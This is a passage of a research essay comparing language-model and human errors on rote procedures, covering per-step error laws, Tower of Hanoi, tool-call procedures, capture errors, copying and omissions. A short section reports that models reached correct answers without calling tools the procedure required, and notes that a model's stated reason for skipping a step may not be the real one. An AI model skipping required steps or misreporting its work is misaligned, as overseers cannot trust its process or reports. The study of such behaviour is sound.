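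*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (June 2026) fits a separate per-step error rate for each model and type of task. On one type, a Claude model had a 13.7% chance of error at each step. At that rate, half of its runs should fail within about 4.7 steps, close to the length at which its measured accuracy crossed 50%. According to the paper, errors aren't independent, because a wrong value corrupts everything computed from it. This matters less for whole-run success, since a run that doesn't recover has already failed at its first error. Assuming a constant rate is a more serious problem, because the per-step chance of a first error may change with task length.

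### A law in which errors build up

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, proposed a formula to replace (1 − p)^N for long repetitive tasks. It is based on attention, the calculation that sets how much weight each earlier token gets when a model produces the next one. In a long addition, each step needs two digits and a carry, and the model should ignore everything else. They suppose that a real model gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens, that these errors add up as the text gets longer, and that the model outputs a wrong token once the total error crosses a threshold.

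The formula for accuracy a at length c is

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc^(2α))) / Γ(q/2).

Here γ(x, y) is the incomplete gamma function, the integral of t^(x−1)e^(−t) from t = 0 to t = y, and Γ(x) is the same integral carried on to infinity. The ratio therefore lies between 0 and 1. Two numbers vary with the model and the prompt:

- r is a noise rate, which sets how quickly the error grows relative to the threshold. It isn't the chance of getting a step wrong.
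- q is the number of independent directions in which an error can push the output, or roughly how many wrong tokens compete with the right one.

The exponent α describes how the small errors combine. If they are unrelated, they partly cancel and α is 1/2. If they are all in the same direction, α is 1, the value Raju and Netrapalli use.

With q = 2 and α = 1 the integral is easy to do, and the formula becomes

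a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

For r = 0.0001, accuracy is over 99.99% at 30 steps, 63% at 100, 11% at 300 and 1% at 1,000. Accuracy stays almost perfect for a while and then drops quickly, whereas a constant error rate lowers it from the first step.

The same formula gives the accuracy on long tasks. When c is large, the upper limit y = q/(2rc^(2α)) is close to zero, so e^(−t) is nearly 1 over the whole range and the integral is about y^(q/2)/(q/2). Since y shrinks as c^(−2α), accuracy shrinks as c^(−αq). In the example, αq = 2, so doubling the length of a long task cuts accuracy to a quarter. The paper's main text gives the exponent as −2αq, which must be a mistake, because the expansion in its appendix agrees with −αq.

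### Tests of the law, including Tower of Hanoi

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks: reversing a list, applying a chain of multiply-and-add steps, choosing the non-adjacent numbers with the largest sum, Tower of Hanoi, adding decimal numbers with and without a supplied algorithm, adding binary numbers, and multiplying by 7,869. They ran about 200,000 prompts, usually 200 at each length, on three models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. Netrapalli works at Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models. They excluded the roughly 1% of outputs that a program couldn't read, whereas the arithmetic test counted a missing answer as a failure.

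In their version of Tower of Hanoi, each model had to list the first c moves for ten discs. The discs had shuffled labels so that a memorised solution would not help. The prompt gave a complete method: write the move number in binary, find the position of its lowest 1, and move the disc at that position in order of size. Each disc moves round the pegs in a fixed direction. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew, much as it had in Apple's tests, and the formula fitted the collapse for all three models.

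The published fits imply that DeepSeek R1 fails half the time at about 37 moves, Gemini 2.5 Flash at about 69 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at about 130. The table compares the fitted curve for Gemini 2.5 Pro with the curve for a constant error rate that passes through the same halfway point.

| Moves | Fitted law, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Constant error rate of 0.53% per move |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99.9% | 77% |
| 100 | 74% | 59% |
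| 130 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 20% | 34% |
| 255 | 11% | 26% |

The per-step error rate computed from a single row of the middle column is about 0.002% at 50 moves and 0.8% at 200, so quoting a model's per-step error rate without the length of the run is close to meaningless for this kind of task. The slower fall at the far end has little practical importance, because the fitted law gives a higher chance of success than the constant rate only beyond about 1,300 moves. Both chances are then around one in a thousand, and the run is already longer than the ten-disc puzzle requires.

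The first 255 moves of the ten-disc solution are also the complete solution for eight discs. DeepSeek-R1 scored 18.2% on eight discs in Apple's tests, while the fitted curve for the shuffled version implies about 0.2%. The shuffling is the most likely reason for the gap, because the model has to look up which label belongs to which size on every move and can no longer use the familiar solution. But 255 moves is far out on DeepSeek's curve, where a fit is least reliable.

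Raju and Netrapalli take the good fit as evidence that small random errors accumulate rather than that reasoning collapses. But the fit is weak support for that mechanism, because a formula with two adjustable numbers per model and task can fit many curves that start flat and then fall. The data also don't determine α. Averaged over all tasks and models, α = 1/2 and α = 1 fit equally well, and the best single value is 0.74. They chose 1 mainly because it gives small values of q that are easier to interpret.

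### Where the law breaks down

The exception was plain addition, where the formula fit Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy varied erratically with the length of the numbers. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that this model uses different methods for numbers of different lengths, in which case no single pair of r and q could describe it.

To test this, they wrote a prompt that avoids the word "addition" and lays out seven steps: split each number into digits, reverse the digits, pair them up, add each pair, handle the carries, reverse the result, and join it into a number. Each model had to write out the result of every step. With this prompt, all three models followed the formula. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best-fitting q was only 0.56, which is hard to interpret as a number of directions, so the explanation is plausible but not confirmed.

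Supplying the steps also improved accuracy. On the fitted curves, the length at which half the answers are wrong rose from about 20 digits to 27 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from about 19 to 36 for DeepSeek R1. Apple saw no such gain when it supplied the Tower of Hanoi algorithm, but the addition prompt also required the models to write down every intermediate list.

Labelling each item helped even more. When Gemini 2.5 Flash multiplied numbers using an algorithm that tagged every digit with its place, its fitted halfway point rose from about 8 digits to 17, compared with 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro with the ordinary prompt. The improvement is consistent with the idea that models attend to the wrong tokens, but the new prompt also split the multiplication into smaller pieces.

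### Does the chance of an error rise during a run?

On the fitted curves for Gemini 2.5 Pro, errors become more likely as a run gets longer. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar in Tower of Hanoi with seven discs, which takes 127 moves. Reasoning models went wrong around move 89, and ordinary models around move 23. If every move had the same chance of error, the average first error among failed runs would come no later than move 64, the midpoint. So if 89 is a typical value and not a single case, the reasoning models become more likely to err as they go on.

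*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (September 2026) directly measured how agents' accuracy changes during a run. Agents are models that act by using software over many steps. Their mean accuracy per step was 58% in the first third of a long run and 44% in the last third, and an agent that had gone wrong rarely recovered. The steps were business decisions that needed judgement, which explains the low accuracy, but accuracy still declined within a run.

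By contrast, *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, a forum post by a writer who has worked at METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, reports that the failure rate fitted to agents falls as a task goes on. Both observations can be true because an average over many tasks includes some that are too hard for the model. Those fail early and leave the tasks the model can do, so the average failure rate falls even if the chance of an error rises on each task. The same effect makes the arithmetic test's implied rate drop from 8.8% to 1.7%.

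### Written procedures at work

Office and technical procedures differ from arithmetic because a step is usually an action, such as looking up a record. *Beyond State Machines* (Garigipati, Ayan and colleagues, May 2026) tested models on procedures of this kind for running a mobile phone network. In the stress test, the instructions listed 5 to 50 tools, chosen from a pool of 100, for the model to call in order. Each tool returned one measurement for a region. A run counted as correct only if the calls matched the list exactly.

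Three Qwen models each did 30 runs at every length. The 9-billion and 35-billion-parameter models failed often by 20 calls, and the larger one declined faster. Qwen3-Coder-Next, which is better at calling tools, was almost perfect up to 30 calls but did much worse by 50. Even 30 perfect runs of 30 calls would be only 900 calls without an error, which is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.33% per call (at 95% confidence). The experiment therefore can't show whether the model is more or less reliable than a clerk typing a form.

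Most of the long runs that failed stopped early, with every call up to that point in the right order. Treating this as a per-step error is misleading, because a model that makes 40 correct calls and then writes its summary has failed once, by not continuing.

Checking only the final answer can hide the opposite problem, in which a model answers correctly without following the procedure. *One Step at a Time* (October 2026) gave models standard operating procedures in 12 areas of work. In 2.1% to 4.5% of all trials, a model reached the correct answer without calling the tools that the procedure required. In one area, checks on businesses, this happened in 31% to 49% of each model's correct answers. Given the same procedure, a smaller model also used an average of 20 different sequences of tool calls per area.

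The hardest test of this kind does not measure rote execution, though it appears to. *Tasks over Application Manuals* (Soni, Murtaza and colleagues, September 2026) reports on two jobs that professionals do from manuals. One is medical coding, in which the model reads a hospital discharge summary and lists the official code for every diagnosis that counts. The manuals run to more than 3,300 pages, and the 1,000 test cases average 13 codes each. The other job, tested on 200 cases, is working out the offence level of a US federal crime, a number that judges use to find the recommended sentence.

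GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was tested on both jobs in four set-ups. In two it could only search the manuals, and in the other two it could browse them with tools. At best, it produced exactly the right set of codes in 1% of cases and the exact offence level in 15.5%.

Exact match is a strict standard for a list of 13 codes. A human coder who independently agreed with the reference on 95% of codes would match the whole list only about half the time. Without a second coder's work on the same notes, nobody can say how far the 1% is below a professional's score. GPT-5's partial scores were also poor. It found between 27% and 37% of the reference codes, and its offence levels were off by 2.3 to 3.0 on average. In one of the set-ups, 35 of the 200 sentencing cases ended early because a content filter blocked the text of the law, so those cases don't measure how well the model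 follows steps.

Both jobs require considerable judgement. A coder must decide why the patient was in hospital, whether an old illness is still active, and which of several similar codes fits the doctor's wording. Sentencing rules are more mechanical, but someone still has to decide which facts trigger an increase. The reference answers also involve judgement, because the offence levels come from sentencing memoranda, usually the government's, which reviewers checked against the case documents.

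Soni and colleagues traced the first visible error in 50 failed runs. In 38, the model chose a wrong code family or guideline and then worked consistently from that choice. In seven it stopped early, and in five it missed a required item. Tasks based on reference manuals test whether a model can find the rule that applies, and much less whether it can follow one. By contrast, *GTBench* (June 2026) set standard problems about networks of points and lines, where the method is clear. Between 72% and 89% of the failures of four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, came from carrying out the correct algorithm wrongly, for example by miscounting the lines.

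### Models released since mid-2026

Most of these figures are for models that newer ones have overtaken. GPT-5 is more than a year old, the Gemini 2.5 models are older, and Kimi K3 has replaced Kimi K2.5. A search in October 2026 found no per-step error rate for any model released since mid-2026 on a procedure that the prompt supplied in full.

*CLASHarness* (October 2026) comes closest to answering this question. It ran models at a high effort setting on tasks that involve operating a computer, and reported the share of steps at which a tool call failed.

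| Model | Mean steps per run | Steps with a tool error | Mean steps after the last useful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 26.1 | 1.6% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.7 | 1.0% | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.1 | 0.9% | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 17.8 | 0.6% | 1.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 15.4 | 0.4% | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.7 | 0.3% | 6.6 |

These rates are in the range of human clerical error rates, but they measure something different. A model can usually see that a call failed and try again, whereas a typist gets no warning of a wrong digit. The count of failed calls also leaves out actions that worked but were wrong, such as clicking a valid but irrelevant button. A low rate also doesn't mean better work overall. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the fewest failed calls of the six but wasted the most steps at the end.

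*CodeWalk* (2026), also from October, shows that new models still lose accuracy as tasks get longer. Models had to work out how a program's running time grows with its input, for chains of one to ten linked stages. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 68.8% for one stage to 35.0% for ten, and Kimi K3's from 63.8% to 38.8%. If GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 68.8% chance of success at each stage, it would have scored about 2% on ten stages, so its errors were far from independent. The task requires analysis rather than rote work, and a model that can't analyse a stage may still follow written steps well.

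In 2025, Srivastava and colleagues compared GPT-5 models with and without tools such as code execution on 44 kinds of algorithmic problem. Without the tools, accuracy was 16.8 points lower for GPT-5, 15.9 points lower for GPT-5 mini and 44.0 points lower for GPT-5 nano. The prompts did not generally supply the steps, so the tools' benefit includes help with finding a solution as well as carrying it out.

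*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (August 2026) found that running code made models only modestly more accurate at scientific calculations, although it did reduce errors such as lost minus signs. Code can't help if the model has chosen the wrong equation. A rote procedure gives the equation, so code should help much more, provided the model copies the steps into the program correctly.

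Garigipati and colleagues tested something similar with a short procedure for giving a phone an internet address. In three set-ups, the model called each tool itself. In the other, engineers had written the whole sequence into one tool, and the model only had to call it. That set-up produced the most correct runs. Most of its remaining errors came from the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, which called the tool more than once.

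## Do models slip in the ways people do?

A model and a clerk could both get three entries in a thousand wrong, but in quite different ways. Comparisons of the two often conflate three questions: whether the same conditions make errors more likely, whether the errors take the same form, and whether they have the same cause. For example, people and models both skip passages when they copy long documents, so the condition and the form of error are the same. But a person may skip a passage because their mind wandered, which can't explain a model's skip.

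The form of an error is the easiest of these to compare because an observer can see it. Causes are harder to compare because calling an error a slip assumes that the intention was right, and nobody can observe a model's intention. The steps a reasoning model writes out before answering give some indication of it, but they may leave out whatever produced the error.

### Habits that override instructions

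The Stroop test is the classic laboratory version of a capture error, in which habit takes over. People see a colour word such as "red" printed in green ink and have to name the ink colour, but their habit of reading interferes.

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave text versions of 13 psychology experiments to 54 open-weight models and compared the results with published human data. In its Stroop test, a written label stated the colour in place of actual ink. When the word and the colour agreed, models were right 92.6% of the time and people 97.6%. When they conflicted, accuracy fell to 55.5% for models and 92.5% for people. On those conflicting trials, models answered with the word instead of the colour 37.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for people.

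The conflict raises the error rate for both people and models and produces the same kind of error, but the models tested are far more susceptible. Much of the difference comes from small models. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the excess of word answers was about 9 percentage points, and only four of the nine showed it. The panel included no closed commercial models.

If habit is the cause, a stronger habit should do more damage. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) tested this on 11 small open models. One prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor", so "forest" is the right answer and "hospital" is the habitual one. A control prompt gives the same definition to a neutral word. Every model preferred the right answer less strongly when the redefined word was familiar. This loss was greater for words with a stronger pull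 towards their ordinary meaning in three of the four kinds of redefinition, but not for antonyms, such as "small means big".

Wang measured probabilities, which can shift without producing a wrong answer. In the doctor example, Gemma 2 2B favoured "forest" over "hospital" by about 17 million to 1 with neutral words and by about 3,000 to 1 with "doctor". Accuracy doesn't capture all of human Stroop interference either, because the interference slows people down even when they answer correctly.

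The same thing happens in finished answers to riddles. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in 30 such riddles to remove the trick. In their version the cowboy leaves on Monday, three days after Friday. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, got 84.9% of the original riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. The 100 people tested got 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered ones right. On the altered riddles, 90.8% of the models' errors came from looking for a trick.

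The models' errors were also related to what they had memorised. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of each riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The closer a model came to reciting a riddle, the more likely it was to get the original right and the altered version wrong. This is good evidence that the models were recalling the original answer instead of answering the altered question.

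The human figures don't show that people are immune to these slips. People got only half of the original riddles right, so most of them had no memorized answer to give by mistake, and the team excluded the eight trials in which someone already knew the riddle. A fairer comparison would use people who know the originals well. In a well-known psychology experiment, many people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark answer "two", although they know it was Noah. The models also answered without extended reasoning, and Gemini 3.1 Pro handled most of the altered riddles correctly.

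Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily remove the problem. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered 84 mathematics problems and 80 puzzles so that the familiar solution no longer worked. One puzzle included the statement "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem", but advanced reasoning models treated it as a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi. Another described a pair of rabbits as permanently infertile. A reasoning model interpreted this as temporarily infertile, which turned the question back into the famous rabbit-breeding problem.

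Jang and colleagues also compared the reasoning model QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B, which does not write out long reasoning. They counted only attempts in which the model had evidently understood the altered conditions. On altered competition problems, QwQ-32B got 49% of these attempts right and Qwen2.5-32B got 59%. On a second set of problems, the figures were 48% and 56%. Each figure has a margin of error of six to eight points, so neither gap is conclusive. Both models are also old by now.

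In the terms used for people, the rabbit error is a mistake rather than a slip, because the model wrote down the unusual condition, rejected it, and then carried out the wrong plan. The photocopier user who counted "eight, nine, ten, jack" meant to count pages normally and slipped into the order of playing cards. Habit is probably involved in both cases, but a person's habit takes over when attention lapses, whereas the model's working includes a justification for following it.

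Habits can also disrupt instructions that need no reasoning. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) had models do the same task with different kinds of label, such as Roman numerals instead of ordinary numbers. The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model's accuracy varied by as much as 72 percentage points between label formats, which the paper attributes to training that favoured numbered labels. A clerk might make a similar slip by filling in a new version of a familiar form as if it were the old one, but hardly any clerk would go wrong that often after reading the instruction.

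### Losing the place and repeating

The UNRAVEL experiments separated losing one's place from doing the right step wrongly. Kutomanov (2026), in *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, made a similar separation for seven models, most of them small. Each model received a text of random words and a list of rules, each of which replaced one word with another. It had to write out the text with the replacements made. A program then lined up the answer with the correct text and measured three things:

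- *Synchronization* (P_sync) is the share of positions at which the answer and the correct text line up. Missing words and extra words both lower it.
- *Rule execution* (H) is the chance that the model correctly replaces a word that a rule covers, provided that it has kept its place there.
- *Misfires* (F) are cases in which the model replaces a word that no rule covers, again counting only places where the texts line up.

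If π is the share of words that need replacing, the expected share of correct positions is

P_sync × [πH + (1 − π)(1 − F)].

Kutomanov gives the most detail about OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Its synchronization was 66.8%, it made 94.6% of the required replacements correctly, and it wrongly changed 0.66% of the other words. About 9.7% of the words that lined up needed replacing, so the model got 98.9% of the lined-up words right and about 66% of all positions. With the same replacement errors, it would have got nearly 99% of positions right if it had never lost its place. The 66% accuracy isn't typical, because Kutomanov deliberately used texts long enough to make answers collapse, and a model that repeats itself for thousands of words adds thousands of errors.

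The table shows how GPT-4o mini lost its place in 2,958 answers. An answer can appear in more than one row.

| What went wrong | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped before the end | 423 | 14% |
| Skipped forward and carried on | 351 | 12% |
| Merged or swapped neighbouring lines | 253 | 9% |
| Went back and wrote an earlier passage again | 79 | 3% |
| Repeated one line or word hundreds of times | 77 | 3% |

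Among model errors, skips outnumbered returns by about five to one. People in the UNRAVEL experiments also skipped more often than they repeated when nobody interrupted them. But people who lost their place were usually off by one step, while GPT-4o mini left out much longer stretches. It omitted about 1.08 million words, an average of about 1,300 per cut-off or skip if those account for nearly all of the missing words.

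People may repeat a step by mistake, such as shampooing twice, but they don't get stuck repeating it endlessly. Kutomanov cites an experiment by Guo and colleagues in which Qwen3.5 was asked to copy a string of 300 identical characters. It wrote 224 in one attempt and 79,984 in another. A person would probably miscount too, because nothing in the string marks their place, and 224 would be an ordinary human error. But a person would notice something was wrong long before reaching 79,984.

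The copying studies that Kutomanov reviews suggest a cause. Guo and colleagues found that leading models copy random strings almost perfectly, and Wen and colleagues found that copying gets worse as strings get longer and contain more repeated passages. Wen's team proposed that a model finds its place by looking for a passage in the source that resembles what it has just written, so it can continue from the wrong place when two passages look alike. Typists make a similar mistake when they look back at a page and resume at the wrong occurrence of a word. They can prevent it by keeping a finger or a ruler on the page, which works however much the text repeats.

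This account could also explain the odd finding that synchronization got worse in all seven models as a larger share of words needed replacing. The odds of losing the place were at least 100 times higher when every word changed than when replacements were rarest, and several trillion times higher in one model. Factors that large come from a fitted curve, so only the direction means much. When every word changes, the answer no longer resembles the source, so a model that finds its place by resemblance has nothing to match. Kutomanov does not test this explanation.

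The number of rules had much less effect on how well models kept their place. As rules were added, two models got slightly worse, three improved and two showed no clear change. This resembles the finding that people lose their place about equally often on easy and hard steps.

Newer models still make mistakes in exact copying. Zhang and colleagues asked models to reproduce a marked passage from a contract, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best model they tested, got the whole passage exactly right only 56% of the time. Models sometimes replaced a word with a plausible alternative, which is close to the human copying error of writing what one expects to see. They also sometimes copied past the end of the passage, which resembles a capture error because the model keeps copying as the familiar text continues.

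### Leaving things out

According to Reason, omission is the most common human error, and it is common in models too. But people typically drop one step and carry on, while models often drop everything from some point onwards. In the arithmetic and network procedures of Panda's and Garigipati's teams, many failed runs stopped early, and early stops were also the most frequent failure in the GPT-4o mini table. Omissions become much more common as the task gets longer. In a study by Liu and colleagues that Kutomanov cites, GPT-4o translated computer programs and left out substantial fragments in 1.67% of excerpts shorter than 200 lines and in 47.4% of excerpts of about 700 lines.

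Tests that give a model many instructions at once come closer to a person forgetting a checklist item. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on writing a business report with up to 500 required keywords. The best models included only 68% of the keywords when given all 500. Their omission rate of 32% is about a hundred times THERP's 0.3% for a long check-off list, but the comparison is unfair because a person would tick off the words one at a time, while the models had to fit them all into one report.

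The 68% is also out of date. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reran the test about a year later and reported a roughly tenfold improvement. It is a blog post from Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, so it is weak evidence for the exact size of the gain, but an improvement over a year is unsurprising.

Omissions increase in different ways in different models. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports that the strongest models in the 2025 test performed steadily up to a certain number of instructions, after which their performance fell sharply. The curves Raju and Netrapalli fitted to Tower of Hanoi have the same shape. THERP also gives a higher omission rate for lists of more than ten items, although nobody knows whether people show a similar sharp drop.

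People who learn a list in order usually remember its beginning and end best. Models seem to favour only the beginning. Distyl AI, the company behind the keyword test, reports a bias towards earlier instructions, and all seven models Kutomanov tested were less likely to carry out later rules correctly. But *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found no consistent effect of position in lists of ten instructions, and models generally followed the middle ones at least as well as the first or last. Lists of ten may be too short for the effect to appear.

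People following a routine more often forget to do something than do something forbidden, but one model showed the reverse. In another study that Kutomanov cites, Gamage gave Mistral Large 3 some rules about things it must do and others about things it must not do. The model kept doing the required things 100% of the time, but its compliance with the prohibitions fell from 73% at the fifth turn of a conversation to 33% at the sixteenth. This is one model in one test, but it suggests that counting missed steps, the natural check for a human worker, could overlook many of a model's errors.

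None of these tests includes a step that comes after the goal, so they can't show whether models make post-completion errors.

### Memory tests on people and models

Hou and colleagues compared models with people on several other abilities that routine work depends on. The table gives the main measure from five of their tests. The last column shows how far, in percentage points, the average of the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters exceeds the human figure.

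| Measure | People | 54 models | Gap, nine largest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost when repeating digits backwards instead of forwards | 4.7% | 41.9% | +15.1 |
| Saying that an ordinary letter matches the one two places back | 7.1% | 32.8% | +35.1 |
| Extra errors when word and colour conflict (Stroop) | 5.1% | 37.1% | +4.3 |
| Extra errors when neighbouring symbols point the other way | 5.9% | 12.5% | +10.0 |
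| Responding to a signal to hold back | 21.4% | 25.4% | −21.4 |

The models were better than people at repeating nine digits in order (75.0% against 32.7%) but worse at repeating three digits backwards (61.1% against 96.1%). Repeating digits in order is copying, which these models do well when the digits remain in the prompt. People have to hold the digits in memory, so longer sequences reduce their accuracy much more, but they can easily reverse three digits.

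Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, found much better performance with nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Every model repeated lists of up to 20 digits perfectly, while the 50 human participants averaged 6.88 digits. The models were also close to perfect on the other nine memory tests, including repeating digits backwards. Hou's weak results on short backward lists therefore probably reflect the many small models in that panel and the way they had to answer, although the two studies overlap too little to be sure.

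In the same study, models made no errors on lists of digits unless the researchers told them to imitate a person with limited memory. When they did get a list wrong, 87% of their answers had the right number of digits, against 55% of people's wrong answers. The models usually changed a digit or two in an otherwise complete list, which is a poor imitation of human forgetting, so the 87% doesn't show how models themselves forget.

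The imitating models also clustered their errors less than people did. After one wrong digit, people got the next one wrong 71.2% of the time and the models 56.1%. People who lose part of a list tend to lose a stretch of it, while someone inventing plausible mistakes might scatter them more.

The *n-back* test is a better case for studying causes. People see letters one at a time and say whether each matches the one n places earlier. They get much worse as n rises to 3. GPT-3.5 did too, so researchers in an earlier study concluded that it had a memory limit of about three items, like a person. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, tested this by making models write down which earlier letter they were comparing. The weakest models named the letter one place back almost every time, so they were consistently doing an easier task rather than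 forgetting.

Gemma 2 27B began the two-back test correctly, matching each letter against the one two places earlier. About halfway through a list of 24 letters, it was following the one-back rule more often than the two-back rule. Hu and Lewis then planted one-back answers in its record of earlier replies, which made it more likely to keep giving them. The model's own errors had served as examples for its later answers. A person who drifts into the wrong routine might also continue with it, but the model's errors don't come from a human memory limit. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, could name the letter ten places back 72% of the time after working through easier examples, which very few people could do.

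So people and models can make the same kind of errors on two-back tasks, and the same condition makes both worse, but the causes differ. Looking only at the form of the errors would have suggested the wrong remedy. A memory aid would help a person, but a model that was comparing the wrong letters needed clearer instructions and examples.

### Are AI mistakes "very different"?

Security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025) that models do not err in the ways people do. Human errors, they write, cluster around subjects a person doesn't know, rise and fall with fatigue and distraction, and often come with an admission of ignorance. A model's errors come at seemingly random times and with full confidence, so a model could be as likely to get calculus wrong as to claim that cabbages eat goats. They conclude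 that the systems people have built for catching human mistakes won't be enough. The essay relies on examples and gives no error rates.

In routine work, models' errors in long answers are heavily clustered. Amit and colleagues, whom Kutomanov cites, tested more than 50 models on long answers that a program could check. When 15% of the earlier part of an answer was wrong, only about half of the later items were right. Laban and colleagues found that rare but severe failures caused about 80% of the damage when models made long sequences of document edits. Kutomanov also found large differences between individual requests of the same length and difficulty. GPT-4o mini had about 30 times the odds of losing its place at any given word on a request one standard deviation harder than a typical one. The data-entry records from West Africa show a similar pattern, with most errors occurring in clusters.

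Schneier and Sanders were writing about whether errors cluster by topic, which tests of rote execution can't measure. But errors that depend on what a model has memorised aren't random either. Someone who knew which riddles a model had memorised could have predicted which altered versions it would get wrong.

Their claim about confidence has better support. In one of Hou's tests, models and people answered two-choice questions and rated how sure they were. The models were less accurate (65.9% against 72.2%) but more confident (85.9% against 79.3%). The chance that a correct answer had a higher confidence rating than a wrong one was 71.4% for people and 57.3% for the models, where useless ratings would give 50%. Of the 54 models, 47 were below the human figure.

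However, a model's confidence can also be measured by the probability it assigns to each possible answer before it produces one. In 41 models for which Hou's team could compare the two measures, these probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones 76.3% of the time, slightly more often than people's ratings did. The probabilities therefore contained information about likely errors that was missing from the written ratings. The gap in written ratings was also much smaller in the nine largest models, at 2.6 points, though with wide uncertainty.

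In the same essay, Schneier and Sanders also give the opposing view, that many oddities of models have parallels in psychology. They note that small changes in wording alter both people's survey answers and models' answers to prompts, that models favour familiar answers much as people favour what comes easily to mind, and that both can lose track of the middle of a long document.

The strongest parallel is that both models and people fall back on familiar responses. The Stroop and riddle results support this, as does *BrainBench* (2026), which found that models tend to give the answer that is usually right even when a detail makes it wrong. For example, walking to a nearby place is normally sensible, but not when the errand is to get the car washed. Reason's principle of under-specification describes a similar fallback in people when information is missing, but these prompts contain the necessary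 information, and a person who read them carefully would usually use it.

People and models are less alike in how wording affects them. People's survey answers shift with phrasing, but a different style of label changed model accuracy by 72 points, far more than an ordinary wording effect. There is little evidence that the weakness in the middle of long documents carries over to lists of instructions, where either later items did worst or position made no consistent difference.

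The Stroop result can support both positions. A conflict between word and colour affects models and people in the same direction, but small models make many times as many errors. On seven of Hou's 13 tests, more than 70% of the models were over one standard deviation from the human average, and larger models were not consistently closer. Hou's team did not test people on the text versions, so some of that distance could come from the team's changes to the tests. The differences between models and people are too large for those changes to explain all of them, but the figures are imprecise.

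### Fatigue, boredom and long texts

People make more errors when they are tired. A model's parameters do not change as it works, so it should handle its thousandth request as well as its first if each starts with a fresh context. Schneier and Sanders point out that this makes it practical to use some remedies that people would not tolerate, such as asking the same question many times in slightly different words.

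Within a single long answer, however, models do show something like fatigue. In all seven models Kutomanov tested, both place-keeping and rule execution got worse as the answer went on. Amit's team also found lower accuracy at the end of long answers than at the beginning. Kutomanov uses the term *fatigue capacity* for the answer length at which rule execution or synchronization falls to 50%. For rule execution, it ranged from 197 words for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning to about 170,000 for GPT-4.1 mini, although the second figure is extrapolated from the fitted curve, far beyond the length of the texts Kutomanov used.

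The name "fatigue" is misleading about the cause. Unlike a clerk's tiredness, which carries over to the next form, a model's decline ends when it starts a new text. Within a text, the model's own errors accumulate along with everything else, and later steps may copy or build on them. In Raju and Netrapalli's theory, small amounts of attention to irrelevant words add up, which would also produce a decline without any fatigue. The decline is not uniform either. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite kept its place better in longer texts, and three of the seven models misfired less often towards the end of the answer.

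Boredom is harder to separate from fatigue in people, although Healy's typists held their accuracy better when the task was slightly harder. Two of Kutomanov's models showed a superficially similar pattern. When every word needed replacing, the odds of a wrong replacement were about six times lower for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite and 78 times lower for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite than when replacements were rare, but 69 times higher for Nemotron 3 Nano Omni. A more likely explanation than boredom is that replacing every word removes the need to decide which words to replace, and that models differ in how much this helps them.

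Interruptions raise the error rate for both people and models. Chang and colleagues, cited by Kutomanov, made coding agents switch between unfinished tasks and found that the share of tasks they solved fell by an average of 11.5 percentage points. Kimi K3 dropped from 48.0% to 34.5% and GLM-5.3 from 49.0% to 43.0%. The size of this effect can't be compared with the doubling or tripling of place-keeping errors in the UNRAVEL experiments, because the agents were programming rather than following rote procedures and were scored on whole tasks rather than steps. The cause is probably different too, since an agent doesn't have to remember its place as a person does. It may still have the record of the earlier task in its context and use the wrong part of it.

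Models have no counterpart to heat, noise, poor sleep, or the worry about something at home that Reason lists among the causes of absent-minded slips. It is less clear whether they take deliberate shortcuts. An observer who recorded only actions would put a nurse's skipped identity check in the same category as the tool calls that models left out in *One Step at a Time*. The nurse can explain that she knows the patient, and an investigator can check whether she does. A model's written explanation for a skipped step is harder to check, because it may not describe why the model skipped the step.

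## How many errors does checking remove, for people and for models?

The calculations so far assume a checker who catches nine errors in ten. At one error per 1,000 moves, that checker raises the chance of finishing an eight-disc Tower of Hanoi with no uncorrected errors from 77% to 97%. Checkers in experiments have often caught a much smaller share, and how many errors they catch depends heavily on whether they review the work or redo it.

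### Looking again and doing it again

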